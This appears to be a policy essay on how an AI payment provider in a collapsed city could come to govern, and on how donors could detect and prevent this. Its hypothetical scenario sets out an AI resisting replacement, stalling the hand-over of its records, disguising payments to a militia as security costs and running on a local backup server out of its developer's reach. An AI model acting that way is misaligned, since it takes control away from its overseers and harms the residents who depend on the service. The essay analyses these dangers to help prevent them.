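A Taliban judge could hear a case during a power cut, but an AI in a foreign data centre needs electricity in the city, a local phone network, an international connection and a working data centre. If each worked on 99 percent of days and failed independently, all four would work on about 96 percent. The service would be down for about two weeks a year, enough that people would keep some cash at home. It could be down for much longer in a war, when armed groups cut networks on purpose.

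The owner is another weak point, because foreign governments can pressure a company in ways they cannot pressure a gang. The United States did this in 2001 when it froze Al Barakaat's assets. An operator could avoid some of this pressure by running the AI on a server inside the city. The AI might then keep working after the international connection failed or the owner withdrew, but a militia could more easily seize it.

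A government can also weaken a payment provider by making it easier for customers to leave. Somalia's central bank plans to connect 14 banks and eight mobile money and e-wallet providers through one instant payment system, according to Axadle's *Somalia to Expand Instant Payment System Linking Banks and Mobile Money Platforms* (2026). Customers could then switch from Hormuud to a rival and still pay people who had stayed. Connecting the mobile money companies was still a plan in July 2026. A failed state might have no central bank able to attempt this, so an AI provider there could keep its users more easily.

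### How far nine cases can be trusted

The sample is very small. Even if half of all unarmed providers in war zones eventually gained authority, three picked at random would all lack it one time in eight. These three were also not chosen at random, because large providers that have survived for years attract the most research.

Failed attempts to gain authority leave little record. If a phone company tried to make rules for a district and a militia burned down its office within a week, few people outside the district might hear of it. Leaving out such failures makes authority look easier to gain than it is. Quiet successes like Hassan's are also easy to miss, and their absence makes it look harder.

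Researchers have better figures for armed groups, and these suggest that the Taliban's success with courts is not typical. Grasse and colleagues cite one dataset in which only 28 percent of rebel groups ran any kind of court. They also cite a study by the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, who found no correlation between having courts and winning the war. But a group can entrench itself without winning. The PCC has never tried to overthrow the Brazilian state, and groups that lost their wars may have governed some villages for decades.

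The cases also include no AI in a failed state, since the AI systems all worked under functioning governments and people ran the services in the war zones. The AI systems also did narrow jobs. Togo's algorithm ranked people by poverty in 2020 and could not negotiate with a militia or hire a driver. A more capable AI could try both, so the record probably understates what a later system could do.

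## How a misaligned AI provider might entrench itself, and what would stop it

Hormuud, SpaceX and the World Food Programme didn't set out to govern anyone. Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI might also gain power without setting out to, by doing work that people could no longer do without it.

### How being needed could turn into power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states look after their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil revenue need their citizens less and respond to them less. If AI systems earned most of a country's income and did the work of its police and soldiers, its government would have even less reason to respond to its citizens.

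AI could become entrenched without anyone planning it, even if every AI did what its owner asked. Firms and governments would hand over one task after another because the AI did it better or more cheaply.

The argument is about working states that use a great deal of AI. But an AI that pays wages in a collapsed city with a donor's money resembles an oil state in that it needs no taxes from the people it pays. It could also free an armed group from needing to tax them. Al-Shabaab had reason to relax its unpopular ban on mobile money because it taxed the people who were complaining. A militia funded by fees from a donor-funded payment system could ignore such complaints more easily.

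*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses on why people might be unable to stop relying on AI. In its scenario, AI systems start by writing emails and eventually manage supply chains that no person could manage. Companies that refuse to use AI lose to competitors that use it. People also lose the skills they would need to take back the work, until switching off the AI would be like switching off the power grid.

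This argument depends on competition between businesses, and a collapsed city may have too few businesses for competition to matter much. People there would come to depend on an AI because the banks had closed. They could still lose skills in the same way, though. If the ministry's payroll clerks emigrate after the AI takes over their work, nobody will be left who can do it by hand.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious. They say that switching off a dangerous AI works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the parts that cause it, and can stop them without causing something worse. When a hospital or a payment network relies on the AI, stopping it may well do that, so an organisation with the legal right and physical means to stop it can still keep it running because it has no alternative. They give no probabilities, but they don't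 consider this inevitable, because a separate fallback system, staff who can still do the work and a rehearsed handover all make stopping less disruptive.

### A lawful provider and an escaped one

An AI could arrive in a failed state under a contract, or it could escape from its developer and look for somewhere to hide. A lawful provider starts with users, money and access to records, but its owner can switch it off. An escaped system has to find its own computers, income and helpers, though it has no owner to obey.

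Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI could copy North Korea, which has made billions from hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The AI could then spread copies of itself across several data centres and blackmail anyone who opposed it. An older essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes how AIs might persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or make a deal with a government to defend some territory. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, but that is a long way from surviving without a developer's servers and money.

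In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein connects escaped or rebellious AIs with weak states. He cites research finding that states with weak political institutions are especially prone to civil war, and suggests that AIs could win such a war and form a state. They might work up to this gradually, starting with strikes and pooled funds and later adding police forces and taxes. But AIs would be the ones protected and taxed, so Goldstein's account does little to explain why human residents would obey.

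In fiction about escaped AIs, weak states are mostly victims. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is an offshoot of *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to build ever more capable AI. In the offshoot, about 100,000 AIs are running without human control by November 2026, and 70 percent of them only earn money. A small share try to cause destruction, and less developed countries suffer most from their attacks. Many governments make it a crime to pay rogue AIs, though some welcome the extra labour. A reader commented that the AIs would try early on to build support among humans, and the author agreed that some might. The story's most powerful AI eventually negotiates for territory in space.

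In other stories, escaped AIs hide on company servers, run cryptocurrency schemes or manipulate cults. In one, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours, which would make a failed state a poor place for an AI to hide. All this suggests that the people who write such scenarios have given little thought to an AI that governs a town, though the stories aren't evidence about what a real AI would do.

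### From an emergency contract to the only way to pay

In the city from the first section, a donor's AI kept paying nurses after the government had gone. Suppose its training left it with the unintended aim of routing as many payments as possible through itself. It doesn't want to harm anyone, but it treats being replaced as a failure.

With the ministry gone, the donor signs an emergency contract with the AI's developer. The contract lets the AI open accounts, recruit cash agents and freeze suspicious payments, and someone in the donor's office approves its decisions. This arrangement becomes dangerous only if the approval is a formality. If the AI sends 3,000 decisions a day, a reviewer working eight hours has less than ten seconds for each.

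Organisations adopt new systems quickly in an emergency. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink within about three months of the Russian invasion. Togo's government was also in a hurry, but it kept another way to choose recipients. The donor could do the same at this stage, when the AI is easiest to stop, by paying for a second system and putting an end date in the contract.

The AI's service also has to become the only practical way to pay. This requires that banks stay shut, banknotes are scarce, and no rival is doing well. The AI could help bring this about without breaking its contract, for example by treating transfers to a rival's accounts as suspicious. In Sudan, cash ran short and millions of people came to rely on one bank's app. In Somalia, though, Hormuud still has rivals after 17 years in mobile money. A competing company could therefore prevent a monopoly. So could traders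 who kept dollars at home, or a militia that banned the service and was willing to accept the resulting anger.

### Rulings on disputed payments

A payment system that freezes money has to decide who gets it. A baker says the flour he paid $200 for never arrived, and the miller says it did. The AI holds the money, checks their messages and the location of the driver's phone, and rules for the baker, much as an online marketplace would.

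The AI would gain authority only if people followed its rulings even when it wasn't holding the money. None of the nine cases clearly shows people doing this with a machine. Zaad, the Somaliland payment service, leaves its hardest disputes to others, but an AI trying to keep its users might have a reason to decide them itself.

Its rulings could make it harder to remove even if they gave it little authority. After two years, thousands of traders would have won money or had a debt confirmed in its records, and they might worry that a new system would reopen their cases. Taliban courts gave farmers the same worry about their land. Kulveit and colleagues add that if machines write and interpret the law, it may become too complicated for people to use without an AI. An elder would struggle to take over from the AI if he needed it to explain its earlier rulings. The city's elders and traders could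 prevent this by keeping copies of the rulings and insisting that a person hear appeals.

### The alliance with armed men

So far the AI has needed no weapons. Then robbers start attacking the agents who hand out cash. The AI hires watchmen and pays them by phone, an expense the donor might well approve. But a few watchmen can't hold off a militia. When a militia commander demands a share of the fees, the AI has to pay him, find another commander to protect it, or close its agencies.

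If an AI provider pays someone, one of them may end up controlling the other. Goldstein uses a standard model of war that also fits this arrangement. Two sides that could fight over something usually do better by dividing it, because fighting destroys part of it. They may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if one expects the other to break the deal once it is stronger.

Suppose the payment system earns $100,000 a month in fees. If the commander seizes its offices, there is a 30 percent chance that his technicians can run it; otherwise the fees stop. Seizing and holding the offices costs him $5,000 a month, so seizure is worth an average of $25,000 a month to him. The AI could hire a rival militia for $60,000. Any monthly payment to the commander between $25,000 and $60,000 suits them both, and they agree on $40,000.

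The deal may not last. A year later, his technicians understand the system much better, and their chance of running it alone has risen to 80 percent. Seizing it is now worth $75,000 a month to him. The AI won't pay that much when his rival costs $60,000, so no deal suits them both any longer.

Power could also shift towards the AI. If it pays the commander's fighters by phone, it learns who they are, what they owe and how often he pays them late. Once it can pay them to follow another officer, it no longer needs him. If he expects this, he has a reason to seize the offices while he still can. Goldstein thinks this problem would be especially common in bargains between people and AIs, because the AIs' abilities would keep growing.

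These figures are invented, but in the real cases the side with guns usually got its way, as al-Shabaab did with Hormuud. The city's commander also has less to lose than the AI if they fall out, since he can go back to collecting cash at roadblocks. The AI's main advantage over Hormuud is that the commander can't threaten its life or family. If it runs on servers abroad, it can also stop the system from working for him. That might protect it from some of his demands, but it wouldn't make him obey.

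The most likely result is capture, with the commander governing the city and the AI running his payments. But capture might suit this AI, because it wants payments to keep running through it. The commander wants his share of the fees, so both want the system to stay and neither has to control the other. He would judge the land disputes and punish people, so any authority would be his. The AI would get an armed protector with his own reasons to stop anyone from replacing it. An AI with wider aims, such as deciding who could live in the city, would be much more likely to come into conflict with him.

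Outsiders could still break up the alliance. The developer's accountants might notice the payments to a militia, or a foreign government might freeze the AI's bank accounts. Another militia might attack the commander because he had become rich. The AI could disguise the payments as security costs, but only if the developer accepted its financial records without checking them.

### Refusing a replacement

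Eventually the donor hires another company to run the payments. The AI can't openly refuse while its developer can stop it, but it can make the change look dangerous. It warns the donor, perhaps truthfully, that 20,000 people will miss a month's pay. It hands over its records slowly. The commander tells the new company's staff that he can't guarantee their safety. The donor extends the old contract twice, by six months each time.

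Something similar happened on a small scale in Sanaa, where the World Food Programme had trouble punishing a dishonest partner it needed. But a contract the donor keeps renewing is not entrenchment, because the donor hasn't really tried to end it. To be entrenched, the AI would have to keep its position after the donor had firmly ordered it to give that position up.

The donor funds the wages, so it can enforce that order by sending next month's pay through the new company. Most nurses will presumably open an account there. The AI would still hold the traders' balances and records, and the commander could close the new company's offices. But he would then be keeping 20,000 people from their wages, which might turn the city against him.

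To survive the developer's attempt to switch it off, the AI would also have to be running on computers the developer couldn't reach. The donor might have unintentionally provided them by installing a backup server in the city. If the commander guarded that server, an AI that had been running there lawfully could keep running outside the developer's control. The developer could prevent this by keeping only account balances and simple payment software on the server, with no copy of the AI. A phone company could also disconnect the server, unless the commander controlled the phone company too.

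### Reasons to doubt the scenario

An owner abroad can switch off an AI, much as someone far away slowed Ukraine's Starshield terminals. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the owner may not dare to if too many people depend on the service. But outsiders do cut off people who depend on them, as the World Food Programme did in Sanaa and the United States did when it froze Al Barakaat's assets. Dependence would most deter residents and local officials, who couldn't switch the AI off anyway. So the owner's ability to switch it off is a strong safeguard against a lawful provider, as long as the owner notices a problem and wants to act. A company that earns fees from the city might prefer not to look for problems.

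No one would have a switch to turn off an escaped AI system, so governments would have to find the system and agree on what to do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president after a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. An AI behind a payment firm in a distant war zone might be just as hard to identify if the firm's owners were hidden, and would seem much less urgent.

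A poor, broken territory also tends to lack the computers, electricity and fast connections an escaped AI would need. The AI could hire people there and take advantage of the lack of police while running somewhere else. Running there might also be unsafe, because foreign governments have often bombed targets in such places. In the Cold Takes essay, AIs with territory become safer once they have enough weapons and allies that people hesitate to attack them, but a server room in a collapsed city would have no such protection at first. This objection seems right about escaped systems, but it doesn't apply to a lawful provider, which didn't choose where to operate.

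An AI able to manage a militia might have easier ways to gain power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escaped AI that takes over robots and uses them to release bioweapons. An AI capable of that would not need to control a city's payroll. The entrenchment scenario therefore fits only AIs that can bargain with a commander but still need one. Goldstein similarly limits his argument to AIs with roughly human abilities, because much stronger ones would not need to bargain with people. The AI's aims also matter, because one that wants only to keep a city's payments running through itself has little reason to seek power elsewhere.

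In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies over decades, and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, with more and more of people's work consisting of controlling AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a slow change can still be unlike any that earlier technologies brought. Slow adoption also helps only if somebody uses the time to act. Mobile money spread slowly in Somalia, and the central bank still took more than a decade to license Hormuud.

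Their point about control is harder to answer. At every stage of the scenario, the AI continues to operate only because the donor, the developer or the commander lets it. In a failed state, however, the organisation that keeps control may be the militia.

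## Warning signs that a service provider is becoming a governor

In the scenario above, the AI had a good excuse for almost everything it did, from hiring watchmen to warning against a new payment company. Anyone watching such a provider has to look at what it does over months and check the innocent explanations before ruling them out.

The eight signs below follow the steps from dependence to entrenchment. Most of the cases involve people rather than machines, because AI services have so far shown few of these signs.

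| Step | Sign | How to measure it | Who could measure it in a war zone | Case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Users have no substitute | Days that households can manage without the service, against days needed to replace it | Aid workers, by phone and in markets | Starlink in Darfur | War destroyed the alternatives |
| Dependence | Nobody can do the work by hand | A trial day with the system off | Hospital and payroll staff | None clearly; Togo kept staff who could check villages | Trained clerks fled the fighting |
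| Leverage | The service changes in ways that influence unrelated conduct | Dates and places of cut-offs, compared with what users had been doing | Users who record their own failures | Starshield in Ukraine, probably | A fault, a fraud check or a legal order |
| Authority | People bring it disputes outside its contract | Number of such disputes, and how many losers comply when it holds none of their money | Elders, legal aid workers | The PCC, when residents brought it everyday disputes | Nobody else answers |
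| Authority | Officials wait for its decision | Work that stops when the system is down, and how often officials overrule it | Officials, the donor's auditors | PCC bookkeepers, who waited for the leadership | Its records are better than theirs |
| Entrenchment | It collects its own revenue | Share of its costs that fees cover | Traders, the donor's accountants | Hormuud | The donor cut its grant |
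| Entrenchment | It pays guards | Payments to armed men, and whose orders they take | Auditors, local journalists | Hormuud | Robbers |
| Entrenchment | It resists audit or replacement | Refused audits, late records, repeated extensions | The donor, the replacement company | Somali phone companies, which resisted a law for 12 years | Privacy, or danger to staff |

Hormuud shows all three signs of entrenchment (revenue, guards and resistance to regulation) but doesn't govern. These signs are therefore worrying mainly in a provider that people already obey. If a provider shows no signs of authority, they may only mean that it is rich and wants to stay in business.

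### Measuring the signs

A ministry may believe it has a backup for its AI when it doesn't. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sorts a firm's uses of AI by whether it could switch to another supplier, fall back on a slower method, or do neither. He calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the firm has let the staff go or they have forgotten how to do the work. A payroll office may therefore be wrong when it says it could manage without the AI, so the ministry has to test this by switching the system off for a day and checking whether everyone is still paid.

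Authority is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates real conversations with the AI model Claude on graded scales. One measures reliance, with higher scores for users who have trouble functioning without the AI and take many of their problems to it. Another measures how far users treat the AI as the judge of right and wrong. A researcher could rate messages to a payment system in the same way, if the company shared them. But people often ask for advice they don't follow, so a more useful test would be to find 50 people who lost a ruling when the AI held none of their money, and check six months later how many had complied.

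Some signs might appear in public records. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect an AI that had escaped human control. For a lawfully installed system, they suggest looking for contract changes that gradually expand its role and for purchasing that shifts towards fewer suppliers. The donor's government might publish such records, though a collapsed city does not.

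Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check an AI's work less carefully as it proves useful. The donor could test for this by slipping 20 wrong payments into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Bollinger and colleagues warn that nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed loss of control, because none has happened, and nobody has validated the eight signs here that way either.

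### Six days of cash and ninety days to replace

Suppose 20,000 households in the city receive their wages through the AI. Each spends $3 a day on essentials and keeps $18 at home, enough for six days. If the donor switched the AI off, a new company would need 90 days to hire agents, open accounts and load the records. Households would have no money for 84 of those days, and supporting them would cost 20,000 × 84 × $3, or about $5 million. A donor who cared about these people would not switch the AI off over a refused audit, and whoever controls the AI would know this, so the threat is not credible.

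Cash reserves alone can't close such a wide gap. Even in rich countries, officials advise keeping enough for a few days. Sweden's central bank recommends 1,000 kronor per adult for a week of essential purchases (Riksbank, *New recommendations for public payment preparedness*, 2026). The Dutch central bank suggests 70 euros per adult and 30 per child for the first three days (DNB, *Cash in your emergency kit*). Just over 40 percent of Swedish households have the recommended amount (Capital Business, *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty*, 2026). In the city, thousands of households could have nothing even if the average is six days, so a survey should also report how long the poorest fifth could last.

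People need to have cash before the system fails. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card spending in the affected areas fell by about 41 or 42 percent, and cash became the only way many people could pay (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025, *Keep calm and carry cash*). But many cash machines had stopped working too. Withdrawals collapsed in the areas without power and rose in parts of Spain that still had it.

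A second provider makes much more difference. Suppose it already serves 6,000 of the households and can sign up and pay another 2,000 a day. Moving the remaining 14,000 would take seven days, so the last 2,000 would run out of cash a day too soon. If each of the 14,000 kept another $3 at home, $42,000 in all, everyone could last until the switch was complete. The donor's threat would then be credible, as long as the second provider could grow that fast and no militia closed its offices.

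The donor could also threaten to remove only the AI's power to freeze accounts or judge disputes. This wouldn't interrupt wages, so the donor could do it even if fully replacing the AI took 90 days. The Starshield speed limit was selective in the same way. But the donor could remove these powers alone only if the software kept them separate from ordinary payments.

### Who is gaining the power

Suppose several traders criticise the local commander and then find their accounts frozen. The commander may have ordered the freeze, or the AI's owner may have wanted to please him. A foreign government may have put the traders on a sanctions list. Or the AI may have decided on its own that a quarrel with the commander would threaten its payments.

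An apparent warning sign may also be a fault in the model. Shelby describes how a model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse because the people it assesses have changed. A fraud check trained on grain traders might start freezing the accounts of a clan that had moved into the fuel trade.

The donor could judge whether the AI itself is gaining power by using the definition of power-seeking in *SysAdmin* (2026), a test in which an AI model runs a computer system and is supposed to use only the access it needs. *SysAdmin* defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. A payments AI would meet this definition if it opened bank accounts nobody had asked for or rented servers its developer didn't know about. Both actions would leave traces that outsiders could look for.

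Damage alone is not a sign of power-seeking. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Nothing in their account suggests the agent gained resources or hid its actions.

An owner who was gaining power might try to limit control of the AI to a few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could have AI systems made loyal to them, openly or in secret, or keep the most capable systems for themselves. It deals with whole states and with AI far more capable than today's, but a payment company's owner could also have the AI favour his friends. To find a secret loyalty, auditors would ideally examine the model's inner workings and training data, but a donor may not be able to demand that access. A donor could more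 easily open accounts for two similar traders, one of them a known ally of the owner, and compare how the AI treats them.

A government's order often leaves a legal record, such as a sanctions notice. If an armed group is behind a change in service, the AI may treat people differently in the districts that group controls. But the boundary of the affected area is better evidence of whom a change favours than of who ordered it. This is true of the Starshield limit, for which nobody has produced a legal record.

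The donor could ask the owner to order the AI to unfreeze the accounts. If the accounts reopened at once, the owner could have stopped the freeze all along. If they stayed frozen, someone else might be in control, or the AI might be refusing. The donor would need to ask the traders what happened, because the owner could lie about having given the order.

### Safeguards and their costs in an emergency

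Exit drills show whether the donor could leave. British financial regulators require firms to decide how much disruption to an important service is tolerable, and to show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. The European Union has had similar rules since January 2025. Shelby wants firms to apply these rules to AI, and to count a service as failed once its answers become too inaccurate, even if it stays online. The city's donor could have clerks pay one hospital by hand every month. The drill would take the clerks away from other work, and some nurses might be paid late, so during heavy fighting the donor might run it with only a dozen people.

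Using several suppliers helps only if they can't all fail together. The Riksbank advises Swedes to have cards from two networks and a phone payment service that uses different infrastructure. An agreement to make offline card payments possible took effect in July 2026, according to its *Payments Report 2026*. Buying the same AI from two resellers would not give this protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how businesses that used certain Anthropic models through several large cloud platforms all lost access at the same time under export controls, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms.

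A second supplier also costs money, even when the first is working well. A small city may not pay enough in fees to support two companies, and armed men would have another company to tax.

A time limit can stop an emergency arrangement from becoming permanent. Genoa's outside governors, an old example, served for a year. In a war, however, an end date is risky. If the contract expires during an offensive, people go unpaid, and if it renews automatically, the date no longer limits the arrangement. The donor could instead let the AI's power to freeze accounts and judge disputes lapse every 90 days unless a named person renewed it, while wages continued. Thieves might take advantage if nobody renewed the freezing power in time.

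Human review of appeals is slow. If the AI makes 3,000 decisions a day and people appeal 2 percent of them, the donor must review 60 appeals a day. At an hour each, that takes eight full-time reviewers. Someone could bribe or threaten these reviewers, as the Houthis threatened aid workers in Yemen.

An appeal process could help an AI gain authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that an institution that seems to take objections seriously can more easily justify handing further decisions to machines. The paper calls this "legitimacy laundering". One check is to count how many appeals change the result, although a low number might only mean that the AI was usually right. Deliberate errors would also help, because the donor would know which appeals should succeed.

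Published logs let people see how the AI has been deciding. Aqrawi-Whitcomb wants contracts to require a log of decisions for auditors and a public account of the system's data and known limitations. She warns that too many requirements could exclude local firms and encourage paperwork for show, so she recommends a short list of minimum safeguards. In a war zone, robbers could use a public log of who received what to choose their targets. The provider could instead publish its rules and monthly totals, give each user their own record, and send the full log to an auditor abroad. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the monthly totals could include that figure without exposing any household.

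A donor can't arrange all this before the first payday, but at little cost it could make sure the first contract includes expiry dates for the AI's powers and a right to copy the records. A second provider could come a few months later, though switching gets harder the longer the donor waits. If the second provider can sign up 2,000 households a day, every 10,000 households that join the AI in the meantime add five days to the switch.
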